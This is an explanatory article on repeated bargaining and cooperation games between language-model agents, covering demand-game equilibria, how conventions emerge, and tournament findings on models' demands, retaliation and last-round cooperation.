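# Repeated bargaining between language-model agents and the conventions they reach

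## The demand game, repetition and conventions

Research on repeated bargaining between language-model agents examines how AI systems divide something of value with a partner they meet many times. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when someone treats its output as a decision, such as a price to offer or a share to claim. Companies already let such agents shop on customers' behalf, and when buyer and seller both use one, two models bargain with each other. Researchers study this mostly through small games from economics. Because a game fixes the payoffs, they can compare what the two sides earned with what they could have earned together.

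### One round of the demand game

The simplest of these games is the demand game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s. Affonso (2026) ran a version of it on 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player receives what it demanded, and any unclaimed surplus goes to neither. If they add up to more than 100, both players get nothing, and the round is a clash.

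A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium. If either player alone asks for less, it receives less, and if it asks for more, the total passes 100 and it receives nothing. Demands of 50 and 50 are therefore an equilibrium, and so are demands of 90 and 10. With demands in whole tokens from 0 to 100, there are 101 such pairs.

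It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand 100. Each gets nothing, and neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because any demand above zero still pushes the total over 100 and a demand of zero gets nothing. There are no other equilibria. If the demands total less than 100, either player could gain by demanding more. If they total more than 100 and one player demands less than 100, the other could gain by demanding only the remainder. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, exclude the equilibrium where both get nothing by requiring each demand to be at least 1 and at most one less than the total. Even against a demand of 99, a player can then get 1 by asking for it.

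So the theory of a single round specifies only that players should divide the tokens exactly, not who should get the larger part.

Two related games often appear in the same experiments, but their results do not automatically apply to the demand game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a division of the 100 tokens, and the other sees the offer before accepting or rejecting it. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about tokens should accept anything above zero, so the standard prediction is an offer of 1. People offer more than that, out of generosity or wariness of rejection. Affonso cites a mean offer of 40 per cent across 37 studies.

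In alternating offers, the players take turns proposing how to split a pie that shrinks with each refusal. If the pie keeps a fraction δ of its value each time and the talks can continue without limit, the first proposer's share s can be calculated. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer for a smaller pie, so the first proposer must offer the responder δs. This gives s = 1 − δs, hence s = 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent, a small advantage. Delay hurts both players because it leaves less to share. A negotiation by offers and messages that ends without agreement is called an impasse.

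In both of these games, a player who refuses knows what it is refusing. In the demand game, each player has to guess the other's number, so it is impossible to tell from the two demands alone whether a clash came from a bluff or a misjudgement.

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, a player can make its next move depend on the last one, and so punish greed or reward restraint. Economists have worked this out most fully for the prisoner's dilemma, and much of the evidence on language models comes from that game too. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's main version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, though both players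 would do better if both cooperated.

Two common strategies for the repeated game are tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it retaliates once for each defection and forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Whether this threat deters defection depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation yields an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now yields 5 and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more, and defection is better when δ is lower.

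This no longer works when players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a player who thinks only of its own payoff defects then. Cooperating in round nine therefore gains nothing, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. The essay *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* describes this as a competition between strategies, in which a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the last round beats the original, a version that defects in the last two rounds beats that one, and so on. Human players follow this logic only in part. Affonso puts their cooperation in the final round of such games at 10 to 20 per cent.

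In the demand game, by contrast, an exact division such as 60/40 needs no threat, because it is an equilibrium of a single round and can be played even in the last one. Threats can also sustain patterns that are not equilibria of a single round. Suppose two players each demand 35, and each will demand 100 in every later round if the other asks for more. A player who demands 65 instead gains 30 tokens once and loses 35 in every later round. This arrangement can last through round nine even if the players know that the game ends after round ten. They can plan to finish with 50/50 if both have kept to 35 and with 100 against 100 if either has not, so demanding 65 in round nine gains 30 tokens and loses 50. In round ten, 35/35 cannot be sustained because no later round remains in which to punish a deviation.

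A player who punishes the other in the demand game also gets nothing, so the other player may doubt that the punishment will come. Results from the prisoner's dilemma are therefore a fair guide to whether a model retaliates and forgives, but a poor guide to the share it will demand. Affonso found no link between a model's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and its demands in bargaining.

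### Conventions, and how players could arrive at one

With so many divisions available, players need some reason to expect a particular one. A convention is a pattern of division that each side expects and has no reason to leave while the other keeps to it. David Hume gave the example in 1739 of two men who row a boat in time with each other though neither has promised anything.

Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, distinguishes a norm from a mere equilibrium. If two strangers happen to demand 43 and 57 cents of a dollar, neither can gain by changing their demand, but the division is peculiar to that pair. An equal split is a norm because everyone knows it is customary. Experiments that Young cites show this distinction in behaviour. Two people divided a pile of chips and lost them all if they failed to agree in time. When the chips were worth the same to both, most pairs split them equally.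 When the chips were worth different amounts to each player, an equal split could mean equal chips or equal money, and disagreements rose substantially. A pair that plays many rounds can also come to expect a split as unusual as 43/57, based on its own record.

In 1993 H. Peyton Young published a model of how expectations of this kind could develop without anyone planning them. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes the mechanism. Two populations, such as buyers and sellers, each supply one player for every round of the demand game. Each player looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands, uses their frequencies to forecast the opponent's demand, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability ε, the player instead picks a demand at random. These errors eventually dislodge any convention, but some conventions are much harder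 to dislodge than others, and as ε shrinks the process spends nearly all its time at the one that is hardest to dislodge.

Between similar players that is the equal split, and a short calculation shows why. Let the only possible demands be 30, 50 and 70.

- Under a 70/30 convention, suppose a fraction p of the demands that the stronger side samples are mistaken 50s. Asking for 70 now pays 70(1 − p) on average, while asking for 50 pays 50 for certain. The stronger side gives way once p exceeds 2/7, about 29 per cent.
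- Under a 50/50 convention, the errors that do damage soonest are mistaken 70s. Asking for 50 pays 50(1 − p) and asking for 30 pays a sure 30, so a player gives way only when p exceeds 40 per cent.

The side that gets 70 has a comfortable retreat and needs little persuading to take it.

That result depends partly on the two populations being similar. A player who sees only a small sample changes its mind after a few unlucky observations, so in theory the less informed population ends up with less. Young reports an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that supports this prediction. Six human buyers played 50 rounds against a programmed seller over a pie of 17 units, chosen so that nobody could ask for exactly half. Play settled on a norm in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average, and the buyers' share ranged from 9 to 14 units. Buyers who were well connected to one another, and so saw more of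 the seller's past demands, asked for about 10 per cent more than buyers in a sparse network. The result also depends on how players make mistakes, and *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) derives a different long-run division under a different error rule.

Reaching the long-run outcome can also take a very long time. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a population whose members remember their last few opponents and choose among demands of 30, 50 and 70. Often the population settled on equal shares. From other starting points it fell into what they call a fractious state, in which everyone demands either 70 or 30, because 50 is never the best reply to opponents who demand only those amounts. Players clashed when both demanded 70 and left part of the pie unclaimed when both demanded 30, and the average share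 was about a quarter. With ten agents, a memory of 13 encounters and an error rate of 10 per cent, the population took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from this state to equal shares.

They then gave each agent a meaningless visible tag, dark or light, and let agents keep separate memories for each tag. In some runs, early accidents alone led one group to demand 70 from the other, which came to accept 30. Each side was responding sensibly to what it had seen. The agents that got 30 expected aggression and submitted to it, which taught the others to be aggressive. This kind of discriminatory norm wastes nothing, so measuring total earnings would not reveal it.

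Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt the model with agents that learn from their own past profits instead of their opponents' demands. These agents tended to reinforce their initial biases, which made Weisbuch doubt that classes emerge spontaneously. The whole population can also settle on asking for 30 per cent each, which leaves 40 per cent of the pie unclaimed. An agent that has always received 30 when it asked for 30 has little reason, from its own experience, to ask for more.

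### How a language-model agent differs from these learners

The players in Young's model are defined entirely by their forecasts, which change during play. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the game, and only its prompt changes. In Affonso's games, the prompt contains the rules, a history that gains an entry each round listing both players' moves and payoffs, and a question asking for the next move. Any adjustment the agent makes is in-context learning, which *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) describes as adapting to a task from information in the prompt without updating the model's parameters. Deleting the history would therefore return the agent to its initial state.

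Whoever writes the history therefore partly decides what the agent can learn. The same study compares histories that show an agent only its own past actions with histories that also show the actions of others. That choice could be decisive in the demand game, because an agent that sees only "asked for 35, received 35" cannot know that 30 tokens went unclaimed.

A model also may not read its history the way Young's players read their samples. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested models on repeated games in which the right answer depended on weighing a sequence of letters evenly. Models that answered without reasoning first gave too much weight to the last letters. Feedback over ten games did not correct this, and the models grew more confident while giving the correct answer less probability. The task did not involve bargaining, but if the same bias carries over, a single greedy demand in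 the latest round would count for more than the nine fair ones before it, and conventions would be easier to upset than in Young's model.

Developers can make an agent behave more like the textbook learner. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a model uses the record of earlier negotiations to play the part of its opponent and predict what the opponent will do next. It bases the prediction on the opponent's average behaviour so far, which is close to what Young assumed. Both approaches share the weakness of treating the opponent as if it never changed.

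The assumption of short-sighted replies is shaky with only two players. Young defends it by arguing that one person in a large population can hardly affect what everyone else expects, but concedes that an individual in a small group may steer the outcome. In a pair, each agent's demands are all the evidence the other has. An agent that takes this into account can hold out for 60 to teach its partner to accept 40. Young's model is best treated as a benchmark for what would happen if agents only counted past demands and replied short-sightedly. Language models also start with expectations from training, which includes a great deal of human writing about fair shares.

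### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, a model plays a copy of itself, with the same weights and usually the same instructions. (In work on training, the term also means learning from such games.) In cross-play, a model plays a different model. Many experiments also use a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, which follows the same rule against every model, so the models' reactions can be compared. Affonso used all three kinds of opponent, but the nine frontier models played only the fixed programs, once per game, while 16 mostly cheaper models played one another.

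Self-play is easy to run, but its results can mislead because two copies share the same habits and may coordinate well without having adapted to anything. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other. But when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, every larger model ended in mutual defection with an 8-billion-parameter model that tended to defect. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) also reports losses across a wider set of games, scoring models on reaching the outcome that is best for both sides together. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, since superseded, scored 0.80 with its own copy and 0.65 on average with 14 other models, and the drop was largest in the prisoner's dilemma.

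### Ten rounds, four outcomes

Suppose two agents, A and B, play ten rounds with 100 tokens at stake in each, so 1,000 tokens are available in all. Efficiency is the total the two agents obtain divided by the most they could have obtained together.

| Demands in every round (A/B) | A's total | B's total | Tokens nobody receives | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
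| 60/40 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 35/35 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 70% |
| 60/60 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

The first two rows have the same efficiency, and only the separate totals show that A earned 50% more than B in the second. Agent B might object to 60/40, but it earns 50 tokens more in total than it would under an equal 35/35 split. Each time B refuses 40 and the round ends in a clash, it loses those 40 tokens.

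The lower two rows are not equilibria of a single round. At 35/35, either agent could ask for 65 and get it. At 60/60, either could lower its demand to 40 and get 40 instead of nothing. If such patterns last, something is sustaining them, such as a threat, caution, a history that doesn't show the waste, or a belief on each side that the other is about to give in.

Average demands can hide these differences. If A and B both ask for 60 in five rounds and for 40 in the other five, each has an average demand of 50, as in the first row, but each finishes with 200 tokens and efficiency is 40 per cent.

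## What models demand as the rounds go on

### From prompt to number and back

Affonso's demand game uses a loop that Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, designed for games with two options per player. A program outside the models turns the payoffs into rules written in ordinary sentences, then combines the rules, the history so far and a query for this round's move into a separate prompt for each model. It extracts the move from each model's reply, calculates the payoffs, adds the round to both histories and builds the next prompts.

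Suppose the first two demands are 40 and 45. Their total is under 100, so each player gets what it demanded. The second prompt lists both demands and both payoffs, but not the 15 tokens that nobody took. To find that number, a model has to add the two demands and subtract the total from 100.

Affonso's prompts include the current round number and the total number of rounds. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their choice of words partly random, so the same prompt can produce a demand of 40 in one match and 50 in another.

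The history also omits the reasoning behind each move. A model that demanded 60 in round three to test its partner sees only the number 60 in round four, and has to infer why it chose that number. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* calls this kind of history summarised prompting, in contrast to full-chat prompting, where the agent can reread its own earlier replies. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) use a five-round game of dividing a dollar and show each model both its partner's demand and the partner's reasoning.

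### Affonso's tournament

Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including the demand game. The 16 mostly cheaper models form 120 pairs of different models and 16 pairs of copies. The plan was for each pair to play five ten-round matches of the demand game, for a total of 680. The nine frontier models, which include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only single matches against fixed programs. Their developers have since released stronger models.

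Anthropic's six models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the tokens on average. In cross-play among the 16 cheaper models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. Affonso says that OpenAI's newest models demand more than Anthropic's, but gives no figure for them.

In cross-play, the highest average demand was only 1.6 times the lowest, even though the same 16 models cooperated at rates from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in those games, but it demanded no more than about half the tokens on average.

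The figures for the four frontier Claude models need more caution than the rest, because each comes from only a few matches against programs whose demands Affonso does not list. A demand of 36 takes exactly what is left if the program always demands 64, but leaves 14 tokens unclaimed if it always demands 50. The average demand alone therefore does not show whether a model gives way to greedy partners or is timid with fair ones.

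The match counts are also inconsistent. The counts the paper lists for each model add up to 47,969 for the 16 cheaper models and 3,937 for the nine frontier models, which together equal its stated total of 51,906 across all games. The methods description instead gives 54,560 for the cheaper models and about 3,300 for the frontier ones. About one in eight of the matches described for the cheaper models is therefore missing from the list, although a coverage chart's caption calls their coverage complete. The demand results may rest on fewer than 680 matches.

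### What low demands cost

If two agents each demand 36, near the middle of the Anthropic range, their demands add up to 72, so 28 tokens go unclaimed and efficiency is 72 per cent. Each agent earns 14 tokens less per round than it would at 50/50. The pair wastes as much as one that clashes in 28 of every 100 rounds and divides the tokens exactly in the rest.

Varying the demands from round to round cannot reduce this loss. No player receives more than it demands, so two agents that each demand an average of 36 tokens can together take an average of at most 72 a round, and any clash lowers that total. Two agents that average 32 leave at least 36 tokens, and two that average 41 leave at least 18. These pairings are hypothetical for the four frontier Claude models, since Affonso never had them play one another.

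In the first round, when a player knows little about its partner, a low demand can be the best choice. If the partner is equally likely to name any whole number from 30 to 60, a demand of 40 always fits and earns 40. A demand of 45 earns about 38 on average, and a demand of 50 fits about two times in three and earns about 34.

The argument weakens as the history grows. Once a partner has asked for 36 five rounds in a row, a player that still asks for 36 is passing up tokens that, judging by the history, are available. Its demands should rise unless it fears that asking for more would provoke the partner into doing the same.

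### Whether demands move towards 50

Affonso's published results do not establish whether models change their bargaining demands as the rounds go on. The paper gives round-by-round figures only for the cooperation games. For bargaining, Affonso computed the average demand in each match and how much demands varied within it, but the paper does not report the variation. Affonso has released the individual choices, which could show whether demands changed.

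Unless their early demands were very low, the models with the lowest averages cannot have settled quickly on 50/50 in most of their matches. If a model never asked for less than 30 and averaged 36, it can have demanded 50 in at most three rounds out of ten, since seven rounds at 30 and three at 50 average exactly 36. If it averaged 41, it can have demanded 50 in at most a little over half the rounds.

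A simple adaptive rule would have reached 50 almost at once. In the model by Guy and colleagues, a player who last demanded half or less stays near that demand if the two demands exceeded the total, since the other player must have asked for much more. If the demands fitted within the total, the player raises its own in proportion, expecting the other to do the same until they use up the whole amount. First-round demands of 36 and 36 become 50 and 50 in round two, for an average of 48.6 over ten rounds. Demands of 30 and 45 become 40 and 60, so any inequality in the first round becomes the convention.

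The rule works only if both players raise their demands by the same proportion. Suppose both have asked for 36. If one then asks for 50 and the other asks for 64, the amount left if the first player had repeated its demand of 36, the demands add up to 114 and both get nothing.

### Equal shares from the first round

An agent can also arrive at an equal share without bargaining. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found similar behaviour in newer models, though in a different game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total reaches a target of 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

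When six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played together, 99.7 per cent of players paid exactly 2 in every round. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B also paid roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk, even though the target is worth reaching only when the risk, p, is at least one half. When the risk was zero and every payment was a pure loss, only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped paying.

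Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid exactly 2 a round after the researchers deleted two hints at an equal split from the prompt. It could work out that amount from the target. A sentence stating that only the player's own cash mattered had more effect. It brought payments by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite close to zero when there was no risk, but hardly changed them at low risk.

In a demand game, a habit like this would produce demands of 50 in every round, which an observer could easily mistake for a convention the two agents had built. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up more than an equal split required in both Affonso's tournament and the pool game. It was one of the Anthropic models that averaged 41 or less in the tournament, and in the pool game it contributed an average of 20.9 units, slightly more than its share.

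Giving up a little extra can protect against an unreliable partner. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round of the pool game. When Huynh and colleagues put one copy of it in a group with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because exact shares left no margin. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with the same shortfall. In the bargaining game, a demand of 50 is just as fragile, since both sides get nothing if the partner demands 51. A demand of 41 succeeds as long as the partner demands no more than 59, but it gives up 9 tokens a round if the partner demands 50.

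### Restraint that builds over the rounds

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) describe agents that start out selfish and become more restrained as they play. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro and played two games. In the first, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, an agent that bids x against a bid of y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

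The prompt strongly affected the agents' bids. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round converged on the equilibrium, while those told to maximise their total over all rounds changed their bids only slowly. The prompt for the cooperative runs explained why lower bids would benefit everyone and recommended signalling with a low bid, matching a partner who bids low and punishing one who does not. In one such run, an agent bid 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2. In its written reasoning for round three, the agent noted that its profit had still risen from 0.50 to 0.566, and it stayed at 0.1 to encourage its partner to bid lower. This reasoning is coherent, but much of the plan came from the prompt.

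The second game is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total output lowers the price. With the values Yao and colleagues used, an agent that produces x₁ while its rival produces x₂ earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25. Their joint profit is highest when each produces 3.75 and earns about 28.1.

To describe how agents get from one to the other, the researchers suppose that each agent maximises more than its own profit. For two players, the quantity is

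V₁ = π₁ + θπ₂ − (γ/2)(x₁ − x₂)²

Here π₁ is the agent's own profit and π₂ its estimate of the partner's profit. The weight θ measures concern for the partner, and γ measures how much the agent dislikes producing a different amount. Since agents do not know each other's payoffs, they assume that the partner's look like their own. Setting the derivative of V₁ to zero, with γ at zero, gives

θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂

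A θ of 0 means the agent makes the best selfish reply, and a θ of 1 means it weighs its partner's profit equally with its own. The researchers apply this formula to each agent's output and its partner's output from the previous round, the latest the agent had seen. The table tracks agents A and B, with profits calculated from the payoff formula.

| Round | Output (A/B) | Profit (A/B) | θ (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
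| 1 | 5 / 5 | 25 / 25 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 4 / 5 | 24 / 30 | 0.40 / 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 / 4 | 27.2 / 29 | 0.50 / 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 / 3.75 | 28.1 / 28.1 | 1 / 1 |

Agent A's first concession cost it one unit of profit and gave B five. B then reduced its own output, and from round three on, A earned more than it had at the start.

Yao and colleagues also propose a rule for how θ changes:

next θ = max(ε, I) × (τ/T) × exp(−λE)

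I is 1 if the agent can see what each of the others did and 0 if it sees only the total, ε is a small constant, and τ is the number of rounds remaining out of a total of T. E measures how far the partner's output exceeded the cooperative level, and λ sets how strongly the agent reacts to that excess. The agent's concern for its partner therefore depends on seeing individual actions, declines as the last round approaches, and drops sharply after the partner exceeds the cooperative level. A similar rule increases γ when the partner is greedy and reduces it when the partner makes amends.

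This rule does not reproduce the games it describes. After round four of ten, six rounds remain, so θ can be at most 0.6 in round five, but the table shows 1. In round nine it can be at most 0.2, but the researchers calculate 0.6 from the agent's output. The rule also does not explain who conceded first. Both agents had seen the same output from their partner in round one, so the rule assigns them equal weights for round two, but A's weight was 0.40 and B's was 0.

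A single output also cannot determine two weights. When the researchers made a partner overproduce at 5.625, the agent responded by producing 5. They assume θ is zero and obtain a γ of 1, but a θ of −0.11 with γ at zero, which amounts to a mild preference for hurting the partner, fits just as well. They based their rules on the agents' written reasoning and fitted them to the same runs. They report no measure of fit and no test on new games.

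A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably predict how it will play. Three of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could mostly say which of two strategies earned more at a given risk, but they still paid about the same at low and high risk.

### From restraint in output to restraint in demands

In the Cournot game, A's lower output raised B's profit in the same round. A lower demand gives the partner nothing, unless it prevents a clash or the partner responds by asking for more. Yao and colleagues do not study demand games, but substituting its payoffs into their formula shows the difference. While demands a and b fit within 100, the first player's value is

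a + θb − (γ/2)(a − b)²

The partner's payoff is b whatever the first player asks for, so θ has no effect on the best choice of a. Even an agent that values its partner's tokens as highly as its own should raise its demand until the total reaches 100. Only the γ term can make it stop earlier, by limiting its demand to 1/γ more than the partner's.

Suppose that γ is 0.1, that both players have just demanded 36, and that each expects the other to repeat its last demand. Both demand 46 in the next round. Each then expects 54 to be available and demands it, but the two demands exceed the 100 available, so neither player gets anything. Both go back to 46, the most that fits with 54, and the pair keeps alternating between 46/46 and 54/54. Over a full cycle, the average demand is 50 and efficiency is 46 per cent. For a convention to form, one player must stop reacting to the last round or react differently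 from its partner.

The formula assumes that a player knows what its partner will demand. If the player is unsure, concern for the partner lowers its best demand, because a clash destroys the partner's tokens too. That concern could then contribute to average demands in the thirties, but only while the uncertainty lasts.

The agents' assumption that a partner resembles them may carry over more directly. A player who expects its partner to make the same demand should ask for 50, the most both can demand without a clash. It can work this out before the first round.

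## Retaliation, forgiveness and the last round

An agent may open at 50 because it expects its partner to do the same. If the partner demands 60 instead, the agent can concede by asking for 40, or keep asking for 50 and accept clashes until the partner lowers its demand.

### What resistance costs

Conceding earns 40 tokens a round, or 40T over T rounds. Holding at 50 earns nothing in each clash and 50 a round once the partner yields, so the total after k clashes is 50(T − k). That is more than 40T only when k is less than T/5. In a ten-round game, one clash followed by 50/50 splits earns 450 tokens, compared with 400 for conceding at once. Two clashes earn 400, and three earn 350.

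The player does not know k in advance. Suppose it will risk one clash and concede from round two if the partner has not yielded. It finishes with 450 tokens if the partner yields and 360 if not, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner yields is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

Resistance also becomes less worthwhile as the game goes on. By resisting a demand of 60, a player gives up 40 tokens in the current round and can gain 10 in each later round, so it comes out ahead only if more than five rounds remain, counting the current one. From round six of ten, a player that cares only about its own tokens has nothing to gain by resisting a demand of 60 that it expects to see again. A player gives up less by resisting a more extreme demand. Conceding to a demand of 80 earns only 20 a round, so holding at 50 earns more over ten rounds as long as the partner yields within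 five clashes.

The greedy player faces a similar calculation. If it sticks to 60 and the other side concedes after one clash, it earns 540 tokens instead of the 500 it would get at 50/50, but after two clashes it earns only 480. So once a pair has clashed twice, neither player can earn more than it would have by conceding at the start. But the lost tokens can't be recovered, and with eight rounds left, a player that gets its way after one more clash would still earn more than by conceding now. The same reasoning can therefore lead both into a third clash.

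### How models answer a defection

Most measurements of retaliation in language models come from cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers summarise retaliation with two rates: how often a model cooperates when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperates when its partner defected. A model playing tit-for-tat would score 100 per cent on the first and 0 per cent on the second.

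Affonso calculated both rates for all 25 models in the tournament, pooling results from ten cooperation games and every kind of opponent. The table shows four of the models. Its last two columns show what a partner would earn per round by always cooperating or always defecting, estimated from these rates and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Steady cooperator earns | Steady defector earns |
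|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Affonso sorts 17 of the 25 models into four main types. Strict reciprocators, such as Opus 4.6, usually return cooperation and rarely cooperate after a defection. Grudge-holders, all three of them Gemini 3 models, also usually return cooperation but cooperate after a defection less than 3 per cent of the time. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, defect whatever the partner does. The only anti-reciprocator, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation. The other eight models reciprocate, but more weakly.

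A small difference in behaviour can separate strict reciprocators from grudge-holders. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, yet one counts as a strict reciprocator and the other as a grudge-holder. GPT-4.1, with rates of 72.2 and 1.5 per cent, meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

Affonso calls the second rate forgiveness and likens the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. But tit-for-tat doesn't cooperate right after a defection either. The two strategies differ only when the partner goes back to cooperating, and neither rate isolates those rounds. The opponents also matter, because one of the fixed programs always defects, and cooperating with it again would be a mistake rather than forgiveness.

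Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used a cleaner method. They described the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. This separates cases where only the other player had defected from cases where both had, which the rate after defection combines.

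Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated after their partner exploited them. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated, GPT-4o never did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 21 times out of 50.

These differences would determine how a pair responds to one accidental defection. Two copies of GPT-4o would defect for the rest of the game and earn 1 point each per round. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns exploiting each other, because that model also cooperates after exploiting its partner. Each would average 2.5 points per round, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation.

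Pal and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3 70B contradict the tournament's. The model showed ordinary reciprocity, always cooperating after mutual cooperation but in only 13 of 50 cases after being exploited. Pal and colleagues kept the option labels fixed, asked for a bare answer and used settings that make output nearly deterministic. Affonso used a temperature of 1.0 and describes a procedure in which the letter for cooperation could change between rounds. Under that procedure, a model that follows the letters in its history regardless of their meaning could easily choose the wrong move, so the anti-reciprocal pattern may come from the test rather than the model.

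### Cooperation when no punishment can follow

The models in the tournament could identify the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds, slightly more than its 55.6 per cent in round nine. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds and in none of its 61 final rounds. GPT-4.1 fell almost as far, from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent.

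Affonso interprets the Opus 4.6 result as a sign that training led the model to value cooperation for its own sake. The model's written reasoning still referred to fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. But Affonso concedes that the model may simply not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

As Pal and colleagues point out, a player that wants points should defect in the last round whatever it believes about its partner, so defecting there doesn't really require backward induction. Full backward induction would also undermine cooperation in round nine and earlier, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of going beyond the first step, and its cooperation rate was the same in rounds eight and nine.

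Opus 4.6 may have ignored the round number. It usually cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent defected. If it kept to those rates in round ten, and its opponents had cooperated in about 59 per cent of ninth rounds, it would have cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds. Reciprocity would then explain the figure, without any special attachment to cooperation at the end.

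Pal and colleagues compared games of exactly ten rounds with games of at least ten. All five models cooperated throughout when they didn't know which round would be the last. When they did know, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and it did so in every game. The researchers also varied each round's chance of being the last from 1 to 50 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy throughout.

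Adding one sentence that told the models to maximise their own points had a much larger effect. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected, including in the first round. This is hard to reconcile with a settled commitment to cooperation. It also doesn't look like careful planning, since a player that wants points in a long game should usually try cooperating early and save defection for the end.

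Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave models the same kind of instruction in single-round games, which are strategically like a last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the other recent models they tested defected nearly every time. Cooperation in a final round therefore looks like a default that models follow when they are given no goal. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so how firmly Opus 4.6 keeps to this default is unknown. The behaviour of later, stronger models is also unknown, because the newest models in these comparisons date from early 2026.

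### When retaliation costs something

The rates after defection are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a demand of 60. A selfish player with no interest in punishing anyone would still answer every defection with another in a prisoner's dilemma, but would concede in the demand game if it expected a demand of 60.

One of the ten cooperation games, Affonso's commons dilemma, has nearly the structure of a demand game. Each player harvests up to 50 units and keeps its harvest if the total is 70 or less. If the total is higher, both get nothing. A player whose partner takes 45 can therefore take at most 25 without leaving both with nothing. Conditional rates for this game alone would be a much better guide to bargaining, but Affonso reports only the pooled rates.

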